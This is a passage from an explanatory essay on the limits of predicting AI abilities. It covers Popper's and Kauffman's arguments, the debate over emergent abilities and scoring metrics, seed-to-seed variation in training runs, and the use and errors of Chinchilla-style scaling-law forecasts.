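A few limits in the real world are as firm as the rules of a game. Yampolskiy quotes the example of turning lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, which no intelligence could do, because chemical reactions rearrange atoms without changing one element into another. Chaos also limits what intelligent agents can predict. In the pinball game from AI Impacts, a machine that measured the ball's starting position a thousand times more accurately than people can could predict only about four more bounces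 than they can, and further reasoning from the same measurements would not extend the prediction.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues for a comparable limit in society. When a capable AI system operates at large scale among people and other systems that know about it and adapt to it, the situation has no precedent, so the system cannot predict the outcome from past data. That would make it harder for the system to carry out a long plan and for people to forecast the consequences of building it, so believers and sceptics can both use the argument.

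Known limits leave many possibilities open. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, proposed using the laws of physics to exclude some possible futures. Those laws rule out a machine that travels faster than light, but not one that designs a new virus. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns against assuming that a system far beyond human level could do anything physics allows, since it might still fail to cure ageing or upload human brains. This is a good reason to distrust confident promises, but it is much weaker evidence of a limit than the rules of noughts and crosses, which guarantee that no system can beat a player who makes no mistakes.

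People understand the limits of what is possible better in some fields than in others. Chemists know what each reaction conserves, but nobody has a comparable law limiting how persuasive a speaker can be. Discoveries about how to manipulate people have often been surprising.

People can also mistake their own ignorance for a limit on what is possible. Yudkowsky imagines someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house and thinks of running river water over nearby surfaces. If they saw a sketch of an air conditioner, they wouldn't recognise it as a solution, because it relies on facts about heat and pressure that nobody had yet discovered. They might well have been sure that no device could make a room colder than everything around it. Yudkowsky calls an agent "strongly cognitively uncontainable" when it can win in ways that people wouldn't understand even if they glimpsed them in advance.

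### Popper on future knowledge

The people who invented air conditioning knew more than people in the 11th century, but they were no more intelligent. The philosopher Karl Popper based a general argument on this kind of difference in knowledge in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against theories that claim to predict the course of history. A Mises Wire article sets out his argument in three steps.

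1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational methods, how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. The reason for that premise is that predicting a piece of knowledge in full means already having it. Someone in the 11th century who predicted the air conditioner in every detail, including why it would work, would have invented it.

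This resembles the chess argument, because a complete prediction would give the forecaster what they lack. But it doesn't require anyone smarter than the forecaster, so it applies both to discoveries that AI systems may make and to methods for building better systems that human researchers haven't thought of yet. If progress depends on such a method, the timing of progress is harder to forecast, even with a good record of how quickly existing methods have improved.

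*Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes a passage in which Popper limits his own conclusion. He says his argument rules out historical prediction only to the extent that new knowledge may affect events. It doesn't refute every kind of social prediction, so economists, for instance, can still predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions.

Even within that area, one can foresee that somebody will solve a problem without foreseeing the solution. A forecaster can expect an AI system to prove a particular open conjecture without having the proof, just as Yudkowsky expects to reach the airport without knowing the turns. Some predictions about the growth of knowledge, such as that it will continue or that a particular problem will be solved, therefore don't require the forecaster to have the new knowledge first.

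The reply requires a problem that someone can state, and a reason to think it has a solution. Alchemists stated their problem clearly enough, but they worked for centuries on something that chemistry can't do. People also wrongly rule out solutions, as Brady did with a proof of the five-state Busy Beaver value. So people can forecast an achievement once they can name it, but the forecast may still be unreliable.

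### Uses that nobody can list

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, argues that some future possibilities can't even be named. In *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), he asks whether anyone can list all the uses of a screwdriver. It can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish, and one could rent out the spear for 5 percent of the catch. Kauffman says that the number of uses is indefinite and that the uses, unlike the whole numbers, have no natural order. He concludes that no algorithm can list them all, and that in general none can search for a new one.

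Kauffman contrasts evolution with billiards. Even when the paths of seven balls on a table are too chaotic to calculate far ahead, anyone can state beforehand all the positions and speeds the balls could have. In evolution, Kauffman argues, the set of possibilities keeps changing. A part of a bacterium may turn out to have a use that helps the bacterium survive, and the new use then makes others possible.

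*No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012) gives the swim bladder as an example of enablement. Lungfish made swim bladders possible, and the swim bladder gave worms or bacteria a new place to live. Natural selection favoured the bladder because it helped the fish, not because it could house worms. Kauffman calls what lies one step beyond existing things the "adjacent possible". *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009) argues that nobody can give each possible outcome a probability without being able to list the outcomes. To say that a coin has a one-half chance of landing heads, for example, one must know that it has two sides.

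The argument about listing isn't quite sound, because things without a natural order can still appear on a list. A simple program could print every string of letters and spaces, shortest first, and would eventually print every use that anyone could describe in English. But there are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters, and the program couldn't identify which ones described something that works. In 1700, a description of a radio antenna would have been on the list, but nobody could have understood it. Kauffman has therefore shown that people can't pick out the real uses in advance, which is still a serious difficulty for anyone listing dangerous abilities to test for.

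Kauffman himself uses the argument to draw the opposite conclusion about AI. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that because nobody can list all the uses of an object, an algorithm can't discover new ones. An engine block can serve as a paperweight or crack open a coconut. A planning program could work out the coconut use only if somebody had already told it that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners can break things, and that coconuts are breakable. On this view, only living things can improvise, because only they have goals of their own, and no algorithm will ever be generally intelligent.

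If Roli and colleagues are right, believers can't apply Kauffman's premise to machines. But their picture of AI fits a program with a handwritten list of facts better than it fits a language model. *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, disputes their claim that algorithms lack a history of internal organisation from which to act. One commenter replies that a language model has such a history in its gigabytes of learned parameters. The algorithm that made a radio is even harder for them to explain. They could answer that engineers gave it the goal of making a clock circuit, but no one suggested using a radio to do it.

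### Abilities without a concept

The reply to Popper fails, at least in part, for an ability that nobody has a concept for, because nobody can forecast that a problem will be solved if nobody can state the problem. Testers can't write a test for such an ability, and forecasters can't give it a probability of its own. So Popper's and Kauffman's arguments apply most directly to predicting what kinds of ability a system will have, whereas the chess argument was about predicting its acts.

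But people can sometimes estimate how often something new will turn up without knowing what it will be. I. J. Good, the statistician whose argument about ultraintelligent machines Vinge took up, published a method for this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next observation will be of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. Suppose testers have recorded 1,000 surprising acts by an AI system, and 50 of them were each the only one of their type. The chance that the next surprise will be of a new type is then about 5 percent. The method assumes that future surprises come from the same source as past ones. Kauffman's swim bladder example suggests this assumption may fail, because each new thing, including each new AI model, may change what can come after it.

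People may also have a concept of an ability's effect without having one of the ability itself. The 11th-century householder couldn't have imagined refrigeration but could imagine a cool house. A bank can watch for missing money without knowing every way to steal it. A coarse forecast such as "the system may find new ways to get money" covers methods nobody has thought of, but it gives testers little help in deciding what to try.

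Human inventors have always produced things that earlier people had no words for, so the difficulty of predicting new ideas is not unique to AI. The engineers who built the first air conditioners knew what the machines were for and why they worked, but a trained network may use a new ability before any person has a concept of it. People would then have to learn about the ability from its effects.

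## What emergence means, and whether sudden jumps in ability are real

AI researchers often call an ability "emergent" if a network's makers did not plan it. Much of the case for unpredictable AI depends on this word, but researchers use it to mean three different things.

AI researchers most often use "emergence" to mean a *sudden jump*, in which small models fail at a task almost completely and a larger model of the same design succeeds. Some mean an *untrained ability*, one that nobody set out to teach, such as legal reasoning in a model that learned only to predict text. In physics and biology, emergence means *new organisation*, in which the parts of a system come to work together in a way that lets people describe the whole with a few quantities and ignore the details.

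A sudden jump in ability can happen without any new organisation. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program may be useless until somebody writes its last loop, when its performance leaps only because the program is complete. New organisation can also form in a network whose size never changes.

### The jumps of 2022

In AI, emergence came to mean a sudden jump in ability after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones don't. The paper took the general idea from *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. On a graph of performance against model size, the line for such an ability stays flat at the level of random guessing and then rises sharply, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the flat part.

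The three-digit addition figures mentioned earlier, which rose from 1 to 8 to 80 percent as the models grew, come from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Deep Ganguli and colleagues. They are for GPT-3, a family of language models OpenAI released in 2020. Performance averaged over many tasks rose much more smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues compare this difference to the weather, in which single days vary much more than seasonal averages.

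These models are far behind present ones, but they provide a good example of developers misjudging what more size would do. The larger GPT-3 models did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that the design or the training method might be to blame, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. Google then built PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and the same general design as GPT-3, and it scored well above chance.

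Model size does not reliably predict when an ability will appear, either. On one arithmetic test, performance jumped at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but at 68 billion in LaMDA, a Google model. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat guessing on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice its size did not, perhaps because it had better training data. Wei and colleagues also describe a method for training models to follow instructions that at first worked only in models with at least 68 billion parameters. Other researchers later got a similar result with 11 billion. So an ability that first appears in a large model may soon appear in a much smaller one.

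### Scoring whole answers

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the way people had scored the models. They note that many tests give a mark only when the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model has the same chance *p* of getting each one right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is *p*¹⁰.

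| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

When a model's per-token accuracy on a ten-token answer rises from 0.50 to 0.80, its average number of errors falls from five to two, but it still gets almost nine answers in ten wrong. Raising per-token accuracy to 0.95 removes only another 1.5 errors per answer, yet it lifts the share of fully correct answers from 0.11 to 0.60. Someone who saw only that share would think the model had suddenly learned the task.

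The loss on a token is −log *p*, so the score for an answer of *L* tokens is *e*^(−*L* × loss). As the loss falls smoothly, the score can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply. The climb comes later for longer answers.

Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model whose true success rate is 0.1 percent has about a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so a researcher can easily miss the small ability it has.

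Multiple-choice tests have a similar effect, because the model gets the mark only if the correct option has the highest probability. If the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.33 and a wrong one 0.34, it gets no marks, but a tiny shift between the two would give it full marks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a general case in which a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of model size *s*, as *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, and the test reports only whether *z* is above some threshold. The reported ability then jumps from 0 to 1, although nothing inside the model changed abruptly.

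Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only exact matches counted as correct, performance on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, and the improvement looked gradual. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on exact matching.

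They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on it appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Finally, they produced a jump on purpose, using small networks trained to compress and rebuild photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers counted only the photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability all at once.

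This is good evidence that scoring can create a jump, but weaker evidence that it creates all of them. The four GPT-3 models had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, which leaves a 26-fold gap where the jump happens. A few widely spaced points can't establish that a curve is smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues also admit that errors on different tokens aren't independent. They say that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that they object only to some of the claims.

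### Wei's replies

Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, answered the critics the following year in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He says that people often care about exact match. Somebody who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no more useful to them than −2.591, even though it may be closer.

Partial credit can also reward something other than the ability being tested. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives the example of a model that adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724. The survey counts this answer as only one token away from correct, although it is off by 7,000. A model could move closer to the right string of digits without getting much better at arithmetic.

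Wei's stronger reply is that a smooth measure would matter a great deal if forecasters could use it to predict when the exact-match score will rise, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But Wei says forecasters could not usefully predict certain other abilities even from a model trained with half the computing power. Researchers have since tried to connect loss with performance on particular tasks, with mixed success.

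Wei also answers two objections about the graphs. One is that the jumps come from plotting model size on a logarithmic scale, but he redrew one of the graphs on a linear scale and the jump was still there. The other is that the jumps would disappear if researchers tested enough intermediate sizes. Wei accepts that the curve might then be continuous, but it would still be flat for a long way before it rose, and a forecaster could not predict the rise by extending the flat part.

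The two sides disagree less than it seems, and both can be right about the same arithmetic problem. Schaeffer and colleagues mainly explain what happens in the model, while Wei mainly describes what a user will find.

The user's view matters for safety because many dangerous tasks are all-or-nothing. Suppose a break-in to a computer network takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. The table above then gives the chance that the break-in succeeds, so the jump in the table is a jump in real danger. Testers who score each step separately could see the danger coming, but only if they have thought of the task and know its steps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, raises the possibility of hindsight bias, since researchers may find the smooth measure only after seeing the jump.

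### Jumps under smoother measures

Some jumps remain when researchers stop using all-or-nothing scores. Wei and colleagues had already reported that a few tasks, such as converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, improved abruptly even with partial credit. Du and colleagues found further evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training, including on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The models scored near chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then began to improve. The change was still visible under two continuous measures, including the Brier score.

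Du and colleagues also object to how Schaeffer's team used the Brier score, which can improve when a model has learned nothing about the questions. Take a test with four options, each correct equally often. A model that always gives the first option a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.2 has an average Brier score of 0.78. If it instead gives each option 0.25, its score improves to 0.75, although it is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A smooth curve may reflect this kind of improvement before any real ability appears.

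In a 2025 experiment described in the survey by Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues found a possible cause of real jumps. They mixed invented biographies into a large amount of ordinary web text and trained networks of different sizes on the mixture. Below a certain network size, or a certain share of biographies, a network memorised almost none of the invented facts, even after training on each one thousands of times. Above that point, it began to memorise them. The jump appeared in the loss itself, which is a continuous measure rather than an all-or-nothing score.

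Their explanation is that a network has limited capacity, and training uses it wherever it reduces the total loss most. In a small network, that always means predicting ordinary web text better. As the network grows, each addition of capacity reduces the loss on web text by less, until learning the biographies reduces the total loss more and training starts using capacity for them. If this is right, an ability can appear suddenly even when the network grows gradually.

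Other jumps appear when a single score combines questions on which performance follows different trends. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Wu and Lo sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, they at first got worse at the hard questions, while their performance on the easy ones rose early and then dipped. These trends cancelled out, so the overall score looked flat until both turned upwards at about the same model size. In this case, looking at the two groups separately would have given some warning.

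The largest comparison found no sharp jumps. Sun and Wang analysed public results on twelve well-known tests for two sets of models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569. Performance changed gradually with model size, and on a few tests it declined among the largest models. But a curve drawn through thousands of models from many developers averages over differences in design, data and luck, so it could be smooth even if many of the individual models had improved in jumps.

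*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of AI systems, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported sudden jumps in ability but not others. Researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and in networks' internal representations.

### The luck of a training run

Both sides in this dispute usually compared one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, asked what would happen if somebody trained the same model hundreds of times. Before training starts, the program uses a number called the seed to set the network's random starting values and shuffle the training examples. Runs with different seeds have the same design, data and settings, so any difference in the results is due to chance.

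In one task, Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, so the networks had to apply a method beyond the lengths they were trained on. To make this possible, the networks wrote each answer backwards and were given markers showing which digits belonged together. The researchers trained 200 networks at each size, varying the number of layers and their width separately.

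At many sizes, some networks could do the longer sums and others mostly failed, with few in between. As the networks grew, more runs succeeded and the successful ones got better. Both changes were mostly gradual, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

A gradual change can produce a jump. Suppose, for example, that a successful run scores 90 percent, a failed run scores 5 percent, and the chance of success rises steadily over five model sizes.

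| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average score over many runs | Most likely score of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 3 | 45% | 43% | 5% |
| 4 | 75% | 69% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 90% |

A developer who trains one model at each size sees only one result per size, not the average. The most likely outcome is three failures and then two successes, which looks like an ability that switches on at size 4. But the size at which the first success appears depends on chance, with a probability of 19 percent for size 2, 34 percent for size 3, 31 percent for size 4 and 10 percent for size 5. There is also an 11 percent chance that the model at size 3 succeeds and the one at size 4 fails, which would make the ability seem to come and go.

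Zhao and colleagues found this variety in their own results. They trained 250 networks at each size on a second task, counting from one number to another. With the same data and settings, performance leapt suddenly as the networks grew under one seed and followed an almost straight line under another.

They then checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had produced the two groups. They scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously as the model improves, instead of by whether every token was right. The two groups remained. So neither Schaeffer's explanation nor the idea that each ability appears at a fixed model size covers these cases.

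However, no run succeeded below a minimum size. In the addition experiment, successful runs suddenly became possible once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads (units of width) in each layer. In the counting task, no single-layer network, however wide, could handle the longer sequences, although nearly all of them were perfect at the lengths they had trained on. The minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a single failed run at a given size is poor evidence that networks of that size can't learn the task.

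Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used a cheaper method. They took the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an existing language model from Alibaba, and replaced the weights in its final attention layer and output layer with random numbers. They made 80 such copies and trained each one further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions.

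When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10 percent, the copies split into one group near zero and another at or above 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20 percent, all the copies scored about 25 percent or higher. A larger version, with 1.5 billion parameters, consistently reached that level with a 10 percent mixture. The split also appeared in the loss on the MMLU questions, and a statistical test put the chance of such a clear split at less than one in a thousand if the results really formed a single group. The ordinary training loss showed no split, so someone monitoring only that number would not have seen that the partly trained copies differed so much.

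These experiments need some caution, because the two groups of Qwen copies differed mainly in whether they answered in the multiple-choice format at all, a much smaller skill than knowing law or chemistry. The copies also shared everything except their last layers, and they are tiny compared with the leading models of 2026. Nobody has trained a leading model a hundred times to see whether its abilities depend on luck in the same way.

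A third experiment, on English grammar, is more about the kind of ability a model acquires. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, so that "My unicorn does move" becomes "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit all the question examples in training. One moves the first auxiliary verb, and the other moves the main auxiliary, as English requires. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does".

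The researchers trained 80 networks in each condition. In one of the mixtures, most of the six-layer networks always followed the correct rule, but some always followed the wrong one. All of them could do well on sentences like their training sentences, so a tester who used only those couldn't have told the two groups apart. Knowing the design and the data wasn't enough here to predict what a network had learned.

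### Emergence as a way to predict

Krakauer and colleagues think the dispute about curves has little to do with emergence, a word they reserve for new organisation. An engineer, for example, can predict how a fluid will flow from a few bulk quantities, such as total mass and pressure, without following every molecule. In this sense emergence makes a system *easier* to predict, much as the large black patches of rule 146 were easier to predict than its single cells.

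Emergence doesn't have to be sudden. Water could turn gradually from a collection of molecules into something that fluid dynamics describes, and that shorter description would be just as useful. So a smooth curve in a model's performance doesn't show that nothing has emerged. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence that the whole of a large model is greater than the sum of its parts. But his team's experiments measured outputs, and Krakauer and colleagues would reply that the answer depends on what is inside the model.

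They give a further reason to look inside, based on a distinction between two kinds of system. In a "knowledge-out" system, many simple and similar parts produce complex behaviour by themselves. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms are bonded, though no single atom has this property. In a "knowledge-in" system, such as a brain or an economy, the complexity comes largely from a complex environment that the system has adapted to. Language models are knowledge-in systems, since training adjusts every parameter to fit an enormous amount of human writing.

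A language model that does sums may have found a general method, or it may have stored many answers and partial tricks, a possibility that doesn't arise with the orderly behaviour of quartz. The model's test score could be the same either way, so Krakauer and colleagues ask for evidence of a simpler structure inside the network that accounts for the behaviour.

OthelloGPT is one of their candidates. Researchers trained this network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, but found inside it what seemed to be a compact record of which pieces were where. If the network uses that record, a person could look at the board position and predict which moves the network will treat as legal, without following its arithmetic. But a later study described the supposed record as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the record caused the network's choices.

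In more recent work summarised by Berti and colleagues, Yang and colleagues studied how language models continue abstract patterns, such as ABA or ABB, when the letters stand for arbitrary words. Early parts of the network convert the words into something like the variables A and B, middle parts continue the pattern, and later parts turn the result back into a word. The researchers could identify which variable the network was handling from its internal activity more than 98 percent of the time, even for words they had not used to develop the method. They found the same three stages in models from three companies, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. Four versions of the older GPT-2, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, lacked a reliable form of the first stage and did badly at the task.

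Here new organisation and a gain in ability seem to appear together. Size may not be the only cause, because the newer models also learned from different data. Still, someone who knows about the three stages can expect the model to handle such patterns with untested words.

People who think AI is unpredictable can accept all this and still keep part of their argument, because a short description helps only after somebody has found it. Krakauer and colleagues say there is no theory for predicting which tasks models will simply get better at as they grow and which need a change in internal organisation. Their account doesn't assume that emergence means unpredictability, but it doesn't let anyone foresee what the next model will contain.

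### Forecasting when and what

The most useful lesson about timing is to forecast a probability instead of a date or a size. A developer could train many small models, record how often each ability appears, and extend that trend to larger models, along with a separate trend for how well the successful models do. Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasts of this form. Small numbers of runs can miss rare abilities. With 80 runs, an ability that appears one time in a hundred has a 45 percent chance of not showing up at all. Even a perfect estimate for the next large model would give only the chance that an ability appears, and the developer will probably train that model only once.

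It is harder to predict what kind of ability will appear, because testers have to think of a task before they can measure performance on it. Wei and colleagues suggested that the tasks existing models failed were the best candidates for future abilities, and named dozens from BIG-Bench, but people had already thought of all of those tasks.

Forecasters could get around this if they found that many abilities have a common cause. In 2023 Lu and colleagues tested four families of language models on 22 tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models showed almost no emergent abilities, apart from one task that depended on memory and one on grammar. The researchers concluded that most of the supposed abilities came from a single one, learning from examples in the prompt. Berti and colleagues doubt how far this applies to newer models, which do much more. But if it holds even roughly,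 a forecaster who predicted one general ability might also anticipate many particular tasks, including some that nobody has named. Yang's three stages might help in the same way on a smaller scale. In both cases, though, the researchers found the common cause in models that already had the abilities.

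## Forecasting a model's abilities from its scale

A company can usually afford to train its largest language model only once, so its engineers want to know beforehand how well the model will do. They forecast this in four steps from small models.

1. Train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and record the loss of each.
2. Fit a formula, called a scaling law, that gives the loss from the number of parameters and the amount of text.
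3. Put the size of the planned model into the formula to predict its loss.
4. Estimate, from models that already exist, what score on a particular test goes with that loss.

OpenAI needed only the first three steps to predict GPT-4's loss. Wei's doubts about smooth measures concern the fourth.

### A worked prediction

The best-known formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, who trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

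loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since the next word can't always be predicted from the text before it. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is from its limited training text. The best fit had *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

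Hoffmann and colleagues tested their findings by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, and dividing 406.4 by that gives 0.083. The corresponding term for the data is 0.163. Adding both to 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.94.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
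|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's size and data | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

The loss on a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. A loss of 1.94 therefore means that *p* is typically about 14 percent. At a loss of 1.69, it would be about 18 percent.

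Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so Chinchilla used about as much computing power as Gopher, an earlier and larger model. For a fixed amount of computing power, the loss is lowest when 1 percent more parameters would reduce it as much as 1 percent more text, which happens when α*A*/*N*^α equals β*B*/*D*^β. For Gopher, these values are 0.018 and 0.070, so a smaller model trained on more text would have had a lower loss. Chinchilla, a quarter of Gopher's size, did beat it on a wide range of tests.

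### Errors in the predicted loss

The first step can go wrong if the small models perform worse than models of their size could. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with ten times the computing power should make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. They traced much of the difference to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The earlier study had lowered it on the same schedule regardless of how long each model was trained, which made short training runs seem less effective than they could have been. Between the two studies, several companies trained very large models on only about 300 billion tokens.

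Researchers can also introduce errors when they fit the formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from Hoffmann's published graphs and found that the published constants did not fit it. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants had biased the predictions.

Rounding the exponents matters because they apply to very large numbers. A β of 0.28 could be rounded from any value between 0.275 and 0.285. With the other constants unchanged, Chinchilla's predicted loss could then be anywhere from 1.92 to 1.96, a spread equal to most of the difference in loss between Chinchilla and Gopher.

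Besiroglu and colleagues also found that the margins of error were far too narrow. Margins that small would have required over 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. Hoffmann's team acknowledged this, according to *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), which recovered 115 points from one of the graphs and refitted the formula. The main finding, that model size and training data should grow together, still held.

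A forecaster could be wrong about the best design for a given budget and still predict the loss well. For Gopher's budget, Hoffmann's formula gives an ideal size of 40 billion parameters. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to results from a different collection of text, with α and β forced to be equal, and got 70 billion. Yet Hoffmann's formula predicts almost the same loss for both designs, 1.93 for the first and 1.94 for the second.

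The third step, extrapolation, gets riskier the further it goes beyond the models used to fit the formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula accurately describes those models, but that its predictions for larger models become less accurate as the gap in computing power grows. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed a slight curve in their results, which made projections from very small models differ from projections from larger ones.

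### From loss to a test score

For the fourth step, forecasters often use an S-shaped curve, in which the score starts at the level of guessing, climbs as the loss falls and then levels off. Suppose the score on a test with four options per question follows 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + *e*^(20 × (loss − 1.90))). A loss of 1.94 then gives a score of about 48 percent. But rounding β would by itself leave the forecast anywhere from 42 to 57 percent, because a small error in the loss becomes a large error in the score where the curve is steep.

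A forecast may also assume a curve of the wrong shape. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed results from Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of different sizes on several collections of text and given them 46 tests. Scores on only 18 of the tests (39 percent) improved smoothly along a simple curve as the loss fell.

The other 28 tests were irregular in five ways. On some, models got worse as their loss fell. On others, scores changed direction, improved but scattered too widely for the trend to be much help, or showed no visible trend. On the rest, scores stayed flat and then rose along an S-shaped curve, as in the sudden jumps that Wei described. The other four patterns would prevent reliable forecasts even if no ability ever appeared suddenly.

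The choice of text for measuring the loss also matters. A model's loss depends on which text it has to predict, so researchers comparing models trained on different collections need to test them all on the same sample, called the validation set. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending to a passage, the two sets of models followed the same curve when the validation set came from C4. When the validation set was computer code, the C4 models seemed to do much better at a given loss. On CoQA, which tests question answering in conversation, changing the validation set reversed which collection looked better.

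The models and their scores were the same each time, and only the measure of loss changed. One likely reason is that training on more code lowers a model's loss on code without necessarily helping it answer questions about a story. A forecaster who picks a validation set is therefore guessing which kinds of text matter for the task.

Testing details can have a similar effect. Ten of the tests also appeared in a study by Magnusson and colleagues, who used some of the same training text but different network designs and question formats. On a common-sense test, which the two studies gave with different numbers of answer options, scores changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's results showed no trend, apparently because the models' losses were too similar. A trend did appear among Gadre's models, which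 covered a wider range of losses.

The BoolQ case suggests that the 39 percent may understate the share of abilities that could ever be predicted. A test with no visible trend may have one that the available models are too few or too alike to reveal. Lourie and colleagues accept this, saying that scaling laws for tasks are unreliable "under current practice" and that better techniques may help. The figure also comes from one set of models and tests, but it does show that a forecaster can't assume a smooth curve for a new test just because the loss follows one.

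### How much tuning a small model needs

A second study by some of the same researchers attributes the poor match between small and large models to the settings used in training, whereas many researchers had concluded that small models are simply a poor guide to large ones. Engineers choose these settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts. They include the learning rate and the number of examples to process at each step, and a bad choice can make a good design look poor.

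Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with 268 million. At each size they trained the same design with many randomly chosen combinations of settings and used only the best results. With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the law was still too noisy to estimate. With 64 it was clear but predicted the larger models poorly, and with 256 it predicted them accurately.

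Small models need more attempts because fewer combinations of settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. If we treat the attempts as independent, four tries have a 28 percent chance of including a good combination at the smaller size and a 73 percent chance at the larger. Four tries would therefore usually underestimate how well the small models can perform, but not the large ones, and the line fitted to the results would have the wrong slope.

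A thorough search still takes little compute at this scale. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model, training a billion-parameter model once takes as much compute as training a 4-million-parameter model 65,536 times. Trying 256 combinations on the smallest model therefore takes 1/256 as much compute as one billion-parameter run.

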